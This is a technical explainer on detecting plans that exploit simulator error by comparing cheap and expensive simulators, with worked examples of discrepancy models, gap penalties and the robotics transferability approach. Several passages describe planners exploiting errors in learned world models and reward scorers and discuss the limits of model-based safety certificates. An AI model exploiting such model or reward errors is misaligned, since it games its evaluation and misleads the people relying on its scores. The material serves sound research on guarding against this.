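# Disagreement between cheap and expensive simulators as a sign that a plan exploits model error

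## Why an optimizer finds the errors in its simulator, and what a second simulator adds

A simulator is a computer program that predicts how a system will respond to a course of action. Engineers use simulators to test aircraft and chips before building them, and robots use them to compare possible movements before making one. Trying something in a simulator usually costs far less than trying it in the world, so people often attach an optimizer, a search algorithm that tries thousands of options and returns the one with the best predicted result. Sometimes the best predicted result comes from a mistake in the simulator. One defence is to run the same option on a second simulator that is more accurate but needs more computation, and to treat a large difference between the two results as a warning.

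A *plan* x is whatever the optimizer chooses, such as a robot controller, the shape of a component, a policy (a rule for choosing actions) or a fixed sequence of actions. A simulator gives each plan a score, and higher scores are better. Engineers sort simulators of the same system into *fidelity levels* by intended accuracy and usually by how much computation they need. The low-fidelity simulator gives the score f_L(x), and the high-fidelity simulator gives f_H(x). Theplan earns the score f(x) in a *real trial*, a test on the physical or deployed system.

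These models vary widely. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a simulator as any executable mechanism that carries a system from one state to the next, whether it is built from physical equations, hand-written rules or learned components. The survey defines a *world model* as a learned predictor of the results of actions, which may track only a compressed internal state.

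Designers of the tiny coils in radio chips can compute a coil's behaviour with a full electromagnetic solver, which is slow, or with a *surrogate*, a statistical approximation that takes milliseconds. Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HFORD*, report that an optimizer using only the surrogate can return a coil whose predicted response matches the target almost perfectly, while the full solver shows that the coil misses the target widely. This can happen even when the surrogate has performed well on designs held back from its training. They call this an "optimization illusion" and attribute it to searches that go outside the training data, especially near the limits of performance.

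### How search selects overstated scores

Part of the effect is statistical. Even if a simulator's errors are pure noise, as likely to raise a plan's score as to lower it, the plan with the highest score is disproportionately likely to be one whose score the noise raised. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their simplest case, which the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate is then 0.85 too high on average. With 30 equally good options, the average overestimate is about 2.0 standard deviations, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2.

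Real differences between the options shrink the effect, since a truly better plan needs less luck to win, but they shrink it more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. In *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) report a mistake in their original simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 in the original table. It falls to 0.07 only when the values are about three standard deviations apart.

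Simulators also err systematically, so a search can keep raising its score by exploiting the same error. For example, a rigid-body simulator may model slipping feet badly in every gait that involves slipping. If the error adds speed, each round of the search will favour gaits that slip more. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) observe in *Crossing the Reality Gap* that nothing makes an optimization algorithm avoid badly modelled effects that raise the score, whereas an engineer usually knows the tool's limits and designs around them. *Model exploitation* occurs when a plan scores well in a model because of the model's error rather than because the plan works.

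In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) used the cross-entropy method to plan with published world models that predict future image features. This method samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples new ones around those, and repeats. After every round, they executed the current plan in the task's own environment, a computer simulation that stood in for reality. When the task was to steer through a door between two rooms, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling throughout.

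The damage varied widely between set-ups. In seven of thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, the final round failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) gives a reason not to attribute every overstated score to the search. In its navigation tests, the model overestimated returns by a similar amount for every planner, roughly 2.1 points at the shortest planning horizon, and the planner that followed the model's gradients showed no sign of exploiting the model more than random sampling did. According to the paper, the way the model's value estimates were fitted was expected to make them somewhat optimistic before any planner used them.

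High average accuracy does little to stop an optimizer from exploiting a simulator's errors, because the optimizer does not visit average cases. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) give the example of a model that is 99% accurate overall but wrong about one crucial transition, which a policy can learn to visit repeatedly. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) measured a similar effect in learned reward scorers rather than learned dynamics. One scorer for a drawer-opening task reached an accuracy of 0.88 on held-out comparisons, but its ranking of the planner's proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true reward. A scorer for a hopping robot showed the opposite pattern, with a correlation of 0.08 on its labelled data and 0.66 on the proposals.

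Tian and colleagues looked in the model's own output for a signal that would identify plans that exploit its errors, and found very little. They scored how well each candidate signal separated failing plans from working ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on the door task, and no other signal they computed from the predictions or the planned actions scored above 0.63. This makes sense because the search has already selected for predictions that look like success. Success on the door task rose to 76% when they penalized plans whose actions did not match those a small extra network inferred from the predicted states. So a second source of information can guide a search even when no score reliably separates failing plans from working ones. A more accurate simulator is another such source, and it provides much more information.

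### Proofs that hold inside a model

The problem matters for AI safety because some of the most ambitious safety proposals rely on a world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI system should come with a certificate that it meets a safety specification. A verifier produces the certificate using a world model, so the certificate applies to reality only as far as the model is accurate. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the paper says, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%. The limit ε has to hold along the path the chosen plan takes, and searching for a plan makes model errors more likely on that path.

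In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British government research programme on formal verification, Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust in them will depend mostly on their specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. Language models can already write formal world models, but a model that runs may still describe the wrong situation. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) had five language models formalize nine simple games. Of 135 attempts, 134 passed a strict mechanical audit, but only 28 of those exactly matched the reference version. Some mismatches may be harmless, since the comparison also penalizes reasonable alternative ways of dividing up the states. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives a hypothetical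 example of a harmful mismatch, in which a warehouse robot takes a rarely used shortcut that its model predicts to be safe, but forklifts absent from its data use the same route.

### Two gaps, one of them measurable

The error of the cheap model at a plan x is its score minus the real score. Adding and subtracting the expensive model's score splits this error in two:

f_L(x) − f(x) = [f_L(x) − f_H(x)] + [f_H(x) − f(x)]

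The first bracket is the *inter-fidelity gap*, which anyone with both simulators can measure without using the real system. The second is the expensive simulator's *reality gap*, its score minus the real score, and measuring it requires a real trial. The equation is true by arithmetic for any two simulators, however accurate, so we can't infer the size of the second bracket from the equation alone when the first is small.

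Four invented plans show how differently the two parts can combine.

| Plan | Cheap f_L | Expensive f_H | Real f | f_L − f_H | f_H − f | f_L − f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B | 14 | 6 | 5.5 | 8 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| C | 13.5 | 13.2 | 4 | 0.3 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| D | 9 | 12 | 11.8 | −3 | 0.2 | −2.8 |

Plan A is decent, and both models score it about right. Plan B exploits an error in the cheap model, which the expensive model reveals. Plan C exploits an error that both models share, so they agree closely and are both badly wrong. Plan D is actually the best of the four, but the models disagree about it because the cheap model scores it too low.

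An optimizer that uses only the cheap scores picks B, and one that uses only the expensive scores picks C, the worst plan. Filtering out plans with a large gap between the two scores does not help. If the filter removes every plan on which the models differ by more than 1, only A and C remain, and C has the higher score on both models. If it removes only those that the cheap model rates higher, D also remains, but C still wins, 13.2 to 12.

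A and B also meet a stricter definition of exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls two models exploitable when they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, as the cheap model and reality do with A and B. The paper proves that on large sets of policies such reversals are essentially unavoidable unless the two models rank all policies identically or one of them rates every policy the same. The proof applies to any two models of how a system changes, so it covers two simulators as well as a simulator and reality. Because the cheap and expensive models are almost certain to disagree about some policies, the check should measure how far apart they are on the plan the optimizer has picked.

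### Why look at the cheap score at all?

Once someone has run plan B on the expensive model, its score of 6 is enough to reject the plan. The cheap model's score of 14 and the difference of 8 seem to add nothing. If the expensive model is better and available, why compare the two scores instead of just using the expensive model's?

Suppose the fast simulator takes a second per plan and the slow one takes an hour. Testing ten thousand plans would take under three hours on the fast simulator and more than a year on the slow one. But an engineer can run twenty plans on both, record the gaps between their scores, and use them to estimate the gaps for the other 9,980. These estimates can then screen plans that never run on the slow simulator. A plan with a high score on the fast simulator and a large predicted gap probably exploits model error. Mouret and colleagues argue that predicting where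 a simulator goes wrong is often easier than predicting performance from scratch, since a crude rule, such as distrusting every high-frequency gait, may catch most of the failures. They compared a simulator with a real robot, on which controllers that did well in simulation had often failed, but they describe the method as a general way to link a slow, accurate evaluation to a fast, partly accurate one.

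A common tool for such predictions is the *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions that gives a mean and a variance for the value at every untested point. It requires assumptions about how large the values typically are and how quickly the similarity between points falls with distance. In this example, the unknown function is the gap, and each plan is described by one number, such as a robot's stride frequency in suitable units. Before any measurement, we assume a mean gap of 0 with a standard deviation of 4, and a correlation of exp(−d²/2) between the gaps of plans a distance d apart. We then run plan B on both models and measure its gap of 8, with no noise. For a plan at distance 1, the correlation is 0.61, so the predicted gap is 0.61 × 8, or about 4.9, and the standard deviation falls to 4 × √(1 − 0.61²), or about 3.2. At distance 3, the correlation is only 0.01,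 so the predicted gap is about 0.1 and the standard deviation is back to about 4. This prediction is near 0 because we assumed a mean of 0, and only the large standard deviation shows that the models could still disagree there.

The other possible use, which is more speculative, concerns a plan that has already run on both models. A large *measured* gap may be a sign that the plan depends on effects that are hard to model, like slipping contacts or a barely stable gait. If the expensive model handles these effects better than the cheap one but still not well, a real trial would differ from the expensive model too, and a plan with B's two model scores might earn 2 instead of 5.5. This is plausible because the less stable a system is, the more a small inaccuracy in any model changes the outcome, as Mouret and colleagues point out for walking robots.

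It is equally plausible that a large gap between the simulators is worthless as a warning. Engineers often build the expensive model precisely to correct the cheap one's errors. A large gap then marks an error that the expensive model has already fixed, as with B and D in the table, and the expensive score is as trustworthy there as anywhere else. The decomposition allows any combination of the two gaps, so it can't show which possibility holds for a given pair of simulators. Using the gap as a warning relies on the hypothesis that plans with a large f_L − f_H also tend to have a large f_H − f. Testing this requires real trials of plans on which the models agree as well as plans on which they differ.

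## Estimating the gap between two simulators with a discrepancy term

To screen thousands of plans by their predicted gap, an engineer needs a statistical model of how the two simulators relate to each other. The usual starting point is the model that Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, tried out on two versions of an oil reservoir simulator:

f_H(x) = ρ f_L(x) + δ(x)

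The number ρ rescales the cheap score. The *discrepancy term* δ is an unknown function that covers whatever difference remains, and the model treats it as a Gaussian process independent of f_L. Rearranging the formula gives the inter-fidelity gap:

f_L(x) − f_H(x) = (1 − ρ) f_L(x) − δ(x)

If ρ is 1, the gap is −δ, so a negative δ means the cheap model scores the plan too high. If ρ is 0.8, a plan with a cheap score of 14 has a gap of 2.8 even when δ is zero.

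Engineers call the method co-kriging, after D. G. Krige, a South African mining engineer who estimated ore grades from a few core samples. It is still in use. For example, *Parallel Multi-Fidelity Expected Improvement Method for Efficient Global Optimization* (2026) builds its optimizer on the same formula.

### What the formula assumes

The central assumption in *Bayesian analysis of hierarchical multi-fidelity codes* (Le Gratiet, 2011) is that, for any two different plans x and x′, the covariance between f_H(x) and f_L(x′) is zero given f_L(x). Once we know a plan's low-fidelity score, low-fidelity runs on other plans tell us nothing more about its high-fidelity score.

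One of Le Gratiet's examples illustrates the assumption. He predicted the temperature in a fluidized-bed process from 10 measurements, 20 runs of an accurate program and 28 runs of a simplified one. Adding the simplified program did not change the predictions at the ten test points where the accurate program had already run, but it improved them considerably at the other test points.

The assumption rules out some ordinary kinds of error. Suppose a cheap model of a walking robot places the best stride frequency slightly too low, so that f_H(x) = f_L(x − 0.3). Runs of the cheap model on either side of x would reveal the slope of f_L, which would help to predict f_H(x), but the formula cannot use it. Instead, δ has to account for the shift by being negative on one side of the peak and positive on the other, so it is no longer independent of f_L.

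*Multi-fidelity optimization via surrogate modelling* (Forrester, Sóbester and Keane, 2007) explicitly makes another assumption, that the expensive simulation is correct and all the inaccuracy lies in the cheap one. So δ carries no information about the gap between the expensive model and reality. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (Kennedy and O'Hagan) uses a similar term for the difference between a simulator and reality, but this difference is hard to separate from the effects of the simulator's unknown settings.

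### Fitting the model to four expensive runs

The engineer first runs the cheap model on many plans, spread evenly over the range, and fits a Gaussian process to the results. Forrester and colleagues give ten runs per dimension as a rule of thumb, and more if each run takes very little compute. The engineer then runs the expensive model on a few of the same plans, again well spread. If an expensive run has no matching cheap run, the Gaussian process can estimate the cheap model's result.

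In this example, a robot's plan x is its stride frequency, which ranges from 1 to 8 in suitable units. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that we have enough cheap runs to know f_L everywhere and that we have run the expensive model at 1, 2, 3 and 4. The last column uses ρ = 0.8, which the fit will produce.

| x | f_L | f_H | Gap f_L − f_H | δ = f_H − 0.8 f_L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 |
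| 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.8 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 10 | 7.1 | 2.9 | −0.9 |

Before seeing these runs, we assume that δ has mean zero and that the correlation between its values halves with each unit of distance, so it is 0.5 between neighbouring runs and 0.25 between runs two units apart.

The next step is to estimate ρ. Neighbouring runs partly repeat each other's information, and the fit removes the repetition by subtracting half of the previous score from each score after the first. The cheap scores become 4, 4, 5 and 6, and the expensive scores become 4, 4, 4.8 and 3.2. The estimate of ρ is the slope of the best line through the origin for these four pairs. The last three pairs get a weight of 4/3, because the subtraction reduces the variance of δ to three quarters:

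ρ = [4×4 + 4/3 × (4×4 + 5×4.8 + 6×3.2)] / [4² + 4/3 × (4² + 5² + 6²)] = 94.9 / 118.7 = 0.8

The same subtraction turns the values of δ into 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and −1.6. Their weighted sum of squares is 5.76. Forrester and colleagues divide this sum by the number of expensive runs, which gives a variance of 1.44 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Le Gratiet's estimate would divide by three instead of four, because the same runs were already used to estimate ρ, and the standard deviation would be 1.39.

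The last step is to predict f_H(x). *On Some Tunable Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization Frameworks* (Manoj, Georgiou and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-step form in which the predicted mean is ρ times the predicted cheap score plus the predicted δ(x). The variance is ρ² times the variance of the cheap prediction plus the variance of δ(x). In our example the cheap score has no variance, so only δ(x) contributes.

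At x = 5, the cheap score is 11. The nearest expensive run is one unit away, so the predicted δ is 0.5 × (−0.9) = −0.45, and the predicted expensive score is 0.8 × 11 − 0.45 = 8.35. The standard deviation is 1.2 × √(1 − 0.5²), or about 1.04. At x = 3.5, which is between two expensive runs, the cheap score is 9, the predicted expensive score is about 7.4, and the standard deviation falls to 0.69.

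This works better when δ is simpler than f_H, as Forrester and colleagues point out. They demonstrated the method on an expensive function with a deep dip that four runs could not reveal. With 11 cheap runs added, the prediction lay very close to the true curve, and the estimated ρ was 1.87 against a true value of 2. This was an easy case, though, because the two functions differed only by a rescaling and a straight line. Le Gratiet repeated the test and then added a rapid oscillation to the expensive function only. The typical error rose from 0.06 to 1.05, because neither the cheap model nor the four expensive runs showed the oscillation.

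### Reading the estimate for one plan

The plan at x = 8 has a cheap score of 14. It is four units from the nearest expensive run, so the correlation is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 and the predicted δ is only −0.06. The predicted expensive score is 11.1, with a standard deviation of 1.2, so the estimated gap is 2.9, the same as at x = 4.

The gap at x = 4 is known exactly because the expensive simulator has been run there, so anyone choosing a plan can discard the cheap score of 10 and use 7.1. The expensive simulator has not been run at x = 8. Nearly all of the estimated gap there comes from multiplying 14 by 1 − ρ, and ρ was estimated from plans at the other end of the range. A large estimate of δ indicates a known disagreement only if its variance is small, since a large variance means that information is missing, whatever the estimate.

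Suppose the plan at x = 8 is the earlier plan B, which the expensive model scores at 6. The prediction of 11.1 is then more than four standard deviations too high, partly because the standard deviation of 1.2 treats ρ as exactly 0.8. If we count the uncertainty in ρ and divide by three instead of four, the standard deviation rises to about 2.2. Le Gratiet also found that the usual formula gave too small a variance in his oscillating example. A Bayesian version, which averages over the plausible values of ρ and of the variances, gave a suitably wider interval.

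The prediction also depends on the assumed correlation. If the correlation halved every four units instead of every unit, the same four runs would give ρ = 0.69 and a prediction of 9.8 at x = 8, with a standard deviation of 1.7. The four results are only 1.8 times as likely under the first assumption as under the second, which is weak evidence for choosing between them. Le Gratiet had too few expensive runs to estimate this setting in his oscillating example, so he fixed it by hand, using his knowledge of the oscillation he had added. An engineer with a real simulator would not have that knowledge.

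### Why a search ends up where the correction is weakest

An optimizer that maximizes the predicted expensive score maximizes ρ f_L(x) plus the predicted δ(x). Near the expensive runs, the predicted δ(x) lowers the predicted scores of plans that the cheap model overrates. Far from them, it fades to zero and leaves only ρ f_L(x). If ρ is positive, this term reproduces the cheap model's ranking of plans exactly, including its errors.

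In the example, the best expensive score so far is 7.8, at x = 3. The predictions beyond the last run are 8.35 at x = 5, 9.4 at x = 6, 10.3 at x = 7 and 11.1 at x = 8. The models had begun to diverge at x = 4, where the cheap score was 2.9 too high. The search still picks the far end of the range next, because the correction at x = 4 has little effect there and the cheap scores keep rising.

The high variance of δ at x = 8 shows that the point is unexplored, but an optimizer that uses only the mean ignores this. The variance also never exceeds the overall variance that the fit estimated from the expensive runs, however far a plan lies from them. This amounts to assuming that the two simulators disagree about as much in unexplored places as in explored ones. Engineers usually choose the first expensive runs to cover the space evenly, whereas an optimizer chooses plans for their extreme scores,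 so the assumption is likely to fail for those plans.

Running the expensive model at x = 8 gives a score of 6, which exposes the error. Adding this score to the fit lowers ρ from 0.8 to 0.57 and raises the standard deviation of δ from 1.2 to 1.8. The prediction at x = 6, where nobody has run the expensive model, falls from 9.4 to 6.7. If the cheap model overrates all fast gaits, the lower prediction is an improvement. If the error is local to x = 8, one bad plan has wrongly lowered the predictions for many others. A single ρ for the whole range cannot distinguish the two cases. Later work on optimization uses the variance to choose the next run, so high uncertainty about a plan becomes a reason to test it.

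### Several levels, varying scale factors and unranked models

Many simulators come in more than two versions, for example with a coarse, a medium and a fine grid. Le Gratiet links each level to the one below it with its own scale factor and its own discrepancy term:

f_t(x) = ρ_(t−1)(x) f_(t−1)(x) + δ_t(x)

Here t numbers the levels, starting with the one that needs the least computation. He shows that fitting the whole chain is equivalent to fitting a separate Gaussian process for each level, if every plan that ran at one level also ran at the level below. Fitting the levels separately saves a good deal of computation, because the work needed for an exact fit grows with the cube of the number of runs. In a test with 400, 200 and 50 runs at three levels, the calculation was 3.4 times faster. The chain explained 83% of the variation in the most accurate function, compared with 48% for a model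 that used only that function's 50 runs.

The formula also lets ρ vary with x, as a weighted sum of functions the engineer chooses, such as a constant and a linear term. In the robot example, ρ could then fall at high stride frequencies without affecting the slow gaits. But the expensive runs must determine every additional weight, and four runs would leave very little information for estimating δ.

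Other methods replace the linear link with f_H(x) = g(x, f_L(x)), where g is a Gaussian process. The relationship between the cheap and expensive simulators' scores can then be nonlinear and vary with x. Such models can represent a cheap simulator that is accurate up to some threshold and then saturates, but they need more runs of the expensive simulator, which are scarce.

Sometimes the simulators have no clear ranking. One might model a robot's foot contacts better and another its motors, so neither should be treated as f_H everywhere. *Multifidelity Optimization using Statistical Surrogate Modeling for Non-Hierarchical Information Sources* (Lam, Allaire and Willcox) fits a separate surrogate to each simulator and combines their predictions, giving more weight to those with less variance at the plan in question.

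Nasr, Elham and Sheikh (2026), in *MAST*, compared these approaches on twelve problems, ten of them standard test functions. Each cheap run counted as a tenth of an expensive run, and the total budget was equivalent to five expensive runs per dimension. The baseline was an ordinary Gaussian process, with the whole budget used for expensive runs. The original formula with constant ρ had 0.29 to 3.47 times the baseline's error. It did worse than the baseline on nine problems, the nonlinear link did worse on eight, and Lam and colleagues' weighted average did worse on six.

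So adding a cheap model can make predictions worse than leaving it out. A constant ρ was a poor fit for most of the test functions because the gap varied from place to place, but the formula did very well on two functions where a single scale factor was nearly right. An engineer with few expensive runs does not know in advance which kind of problem they have. *Methodology and Challenges of Surrogate Modelling Methods for Multi-Fidelity Expensive Black-Box Problems* (Andrés-Thió and Muñoz, 2024) lists how to tell helpful cheap models from harmful ones among the most important open questions in the field.

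Nasr and colleagues propose a method that gives each cheaper model its own discrepancy term relative to the most expensive one. It beat the baseline on ten of the twelve problems. The method relies mainly on predictions from the expensive runs when it is near them, and on corrected cheap scores when it is far from them. This makes sense for average accuracy, because the cheap scores are the only detailed information available in unexplored places. An optimizer is a harder test, because its search would lead to overrated plans in those same places, where the method relies most on cheap scores and has the least data to correct them.

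### Two aerodynamic designs

Forrester, in *Black-box calibration for complex systems simulation*, applied the constant-ρ formula to two wings. The first was from a small drone with a span of 1.4 metres, and six numbers described the shape of its cross-section. He had 12 wind-tunnel tests and 120 runs of a simple two-dimensional flow program, each taking a few seconds. The program's trends were very different from the wind tunnel's, but combining the two sources reduced the prediction error for the lift-to-drag ratio by 21% compared with using the wind-tunnel tests alone. He measured the error by leaving out one test at a time and predicting it from the rest, which gives only a rough figure with 12 tests.

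The second was the rear wing of a racing car, with 12 design parameters. Simulating the air around the whole car took 12 to 15 hours per design, and simulating the rear wing alone took about an hour and a half. Forrester started with 10 full-car runs and 120 wing-only runs. He then added five designs one at a time. He chose each for its expected improvement, ran it on both simulators and refitted the model. The new designs performed significantly better than the original ten in the full-car simulation.

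The gap between the simulators widened as the optimization went on, and the best design in the full-car simulation was not the best in the wing-only one. The new designs scored worse in the wing-only simulation than in the full-car one, whereas designs that exploited the cheap simulator's errors would have scored better in it. The cheap simulator likewise underrates plan D in the earlier example. A rule that rejected designs for a large gap of either sign would have discarded the improvement. The full-car runs confirmed the designs only in simulation, and Forrester reports no track test of the wing.

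### Current practice

In *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*, Collins, Huerta and colleagues (2026) still consider Gaussian processes a reliable choice when a simulator has a moderate number of inputs and the uncertainty of the predictions matters. They do not cover lower-fidelity simulators, and they discuss discrepancy terms only for the difference between a simulator and reality. But their findings about uncertainty also apply to δ, because it is a Gaussian process.

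One test compared eight methods, each fitted to 500 runs of a synthetic simulator with 12 inputs. All except a simple linear model tended to give 95% prediction regions that contained fewer than 95% of the held-out results. An exact Gaussian process that averaged over its uncertain settings came closest to 95%, but it took 459 seconds to fit, compared with 5 seconds for a fast approximation. The held-out results were a random sample, so results at inputs chosen by an optimizer would probably fall outside the regions more often.

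According to the review, most Gaussian process software emphasizes finding a single best value for each setting, and averaging over the plausible values often requires custom programming. In the robot example, fixing ρ and the variance of δ at their best values produced a standard deviation of 1.2 at x = 8 instead of 2.2.

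## Penalizing plans on which the models diverge

The most direct way to use the gap between two simulators is to subtract it from a plan's score. The optimizer then maximizes

f_L(x) − λ d(x)

instead of f_L(x) alone. Here d(x) is the measured or predicted size of the gap, and λ is a number that the engineer chooses. With λ = 2, for example, a plan loses two points for every point of gap. The search still runs on the cheap model, but it now avoids plans on which the expensive model disagrees or would probably disagree.

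### What the penalty guarantees

Suppose d(x) is never smaller than the true size of the gap, so that |f_L(x) − f_H(x)| ≤ d(x) for every plan, and suppose λ = 1. Let x̂ be the plan with the highest penalized score. Then, for every plan x,

f_H(x̂) ≥ f_L(x̂) − d(x̂) ≥ f_L(x) − d(x) ≥ f_H(x) − 2d(x)

The first inequality holds because the cheap model overrates x̂ by at most d(x̂). The second holds because no plan has a higher penalized score than x̂. The third holds because the cheap model underrates x by at most d(x).

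The most informative choice of x is the plan that scores best on the expensive model. If d is 0.5 for that plan, the plan that the optimizer picks scores at most one point lower on the expensive model. The cheap model can be badly wrong about every other plan, as long as d is at least as large as its errors.

Raising λ above 1 increases the possible loss from 2d(x) to (1 + λ)d(x). If λ is below 1, the guarantee fails, because a plan can gain more from an error than it loses through the penalty. For example, if λ is 0.5 and the cheap model overrates a plan by 100 points, the plan's score is still 50 points too high after the penalty.

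The real score f appears nowhere in this derivation, so the guarantee is only about the expensive model.

### The four plans under different penalties

The next table applies the rule to the four invented plans A to D, each run on both models. An *absolute* penalty uses the size of the gap in either direction. A *one-sided* penalty applies only to plans that the cheap model overrates, so plan D receives no penalty.

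| Plan | f_L | f_L − f_H | Absolute, λ = 1 | One-sided, λ = 1 | Absolute, λ = 3 | One-sided, λ = 3 | Real f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.4 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 9.5 |
| B | 14 | 8 | 6 | 6 | −10 | −10 | 5.5 |
| C | 13.5 | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 4 |
| D | 9 | −3 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 11.8 |

Even a tiny penalty is enough to reject plan B, since C overtakes it once λ exceeds 0.065. But C, the worst plan in reality, comes first under all four penalties, because both models make the same error about it. If C has already been rejected for other reasons, the absolute penalty puts A first at both values of λ, while the one-sided penalty puts A first at λ = 1 and D first at λ = 3. The expensive score alone would put D, the best plan, first.

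This reflects a general limit on penalizing measured gaps. At λ = 1, the one-sided penalized score is the lower of the two models' scores, which is the expensive model's score for every plan that the cheap model overrates. So penalizing measured gaps improves on the expensive model's score only if a large gap is also a sign that the expensive model is wrong.

An engineer who thinks any disagreement points to physics that both models handle poorly might prefer the absolute penalty. But this penalty also lowers a plan's score for performing better than the cheap model predicted, as it would have for Forrester's improved racing-car wings.

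A hard limit t discards every plan whose gap is larger than t and picks the plan with the highest cheap score among the rest. By the same argument as before, the chosen plan's expensive score is at most 2t below that of any other plan that passed. This guarantee does not cover the discarded plans. A limit is convenient when an engineer knows how much disagreement to tolerate but not how many points to deduct for it. However, gaps below the limit are not penalized, so with t = 1 an optimizer can still gain 0.9 points from a model error.

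The optimizer can also treat the cheap score and the gap as two separate objectives. It then keeps every plan that no other plan beats on both, a set known as the *Pareto front*, and a person chooses from it. Of the four plans, only B and C are on the front, because C has a higher cheap score and a smaller gap than either A or D. B and C are the two worst plans in reality, so the person has no good plan to choose. If only overrating counts as a gap, D has a gap of zero and is also on the front.

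### When the gap is only a prediction

The penalty is more useful for plans that have never run on the expensive model. An engineer can make d an upper bound on the gap by taking the gap predicted by a Gaussian process and adding a margin, such as two standard deviations.

In the walking robot example, the expensive model had run at stride frequencies x = 1, 2, 3 and 4. At x = 8, the cheap score is 14 and the predicted gap is 2.9. The simplest fit gave a standard deviation of 1.2, so d is 5.3 and the penalized score is 8.7. The best plan already run on the expensive model, at x = 3, has a penalized score of 7.8. The optimizer therefore picks x = 8, where the expensive score is only 6. The more careful calculation gave a standard deviation of 2.2, which raises d to 7.3 and lowers the penalized score at x = 8 to 6.7, so the optimizer stays at x = 3.

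Even 7.3 is less than the true gap of 8, so d was not an upper bound in either case. This is a general danger, because maximizing f_L − d tends to select plans where f_L overstates the score and d understates the gap. The guarantee requires d to be at least as large as the true gap at the chosen plan, but the search makes a shortfall most likely there.

### The transferability approach

The transferability approach, an early method from robotics, treats the score and the gap as two objectives. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013) describe it in full in *The Transferability Approach*, and the paper by Mouret and colleagues is a short introduction by the same three researchers. They used a physical robot in place of the expensive simulator, so they penalized the gap between simulation and reality (the "reality gap") rather than the gap between two simulators.

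One of their robots had four legs and eight motors, and its score was the distance it covered in ten seconds. Only two parameters determined the motion of all the motors, so the researchers could map the scores of the whole range of gaits, using 5,500 trials on the real robot and 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one important peak. In one corner of the map, gaits scored very well in simulation and very badly on the robot. But many other gaits covered more than 900 mm in both simulation and reality, and looked alike in the two. The method relies on there being such a region, where the simulator is accurate and the scores are good.

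The first step is to define a *disparity* that measures how differently a controller behaves in simulation and on the robot. For the four-legged robot, the researchers recorded the path of its centre in both and added up the squared distances between corresponding points. Unlike the gap in score, which is the difference in distance covered, this measure detects when two runs cover the same distance along different paths.

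Measuring a controller's disparity requires a real trial, so the method predicts the disparity of untested controllers by *inverse distance weighting*. The prediction is an average of the measured disparities, with more weight on controllers that behave similarly to the new one. In a common version, the weight is one divided by the squared distance. Suppose a new controller is at distance 1 from a tested controller with disparity 10, and at distance 3 from one with disparity 2. The weights are 1 and 1/9, and the predicted disparity is (10 + 2/9) / (1 + 1/9) = 9.2.

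The distance is between features of the simulated behaviour, not between motor settings. For the four-legged robot, these features were the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre and its final heading. Small changes in motor settings can change the behaviour completely, and some simulation errors are easy to recognize from the behaviour. For example, Mouret and colleagues mention simulated robots that bounce unrealistically high off the ground, which a threshold on height would catch.

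Inverse distance weighting can mislead an optimizer because its predictions always lie between the smallest and largest disparities measured so far. A new kind of behaviour can therefore never be predicted to have a larger disparity than the worst one already tested. It also gives no variance to show where its predictions are guesses. To compensate, every 20 rounds of the search the method tests one controller on the robot, choosing the one that differs most from the rest of the population, and updates the predictions.

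The search is an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies a population of controllers and keeps the better ones. With 40 controllers and 200 rounds, it used roughly 8,000 simulated trials, alongside about ten real ones. The algorithm kept controllers with different trade-offs between a high simulated score and a low predicted disparity. The researchers then set a limit on the disparity and chose the controller with the best simulated score within it.

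Koos and colleagues tested the approach on this robot and on a wheeled robot in a T-shaped maze, where each run used about six real trials.

| Task | Objectives | Score in simulation (mm) | Score on the robot (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze | Score only | 1,696 | 832 |
| T-maze | Score and disparity | 1,644 | 1,645 |
| Four-legged walking | Score only | 1,294 | 411 |
| Four-legged walking | Score and disparity | 906 | 848 |

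In the maze, adding the second objective lowered the simulated score by 52 mm and almost doubled the real score. For walking, it lowered the simulated score by 388 mm and roughly doubled the real score. Without the second objective, the real walking score averaged 411 mm over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 425 mm, so some of the exploiting gaits hardly moved the robot.

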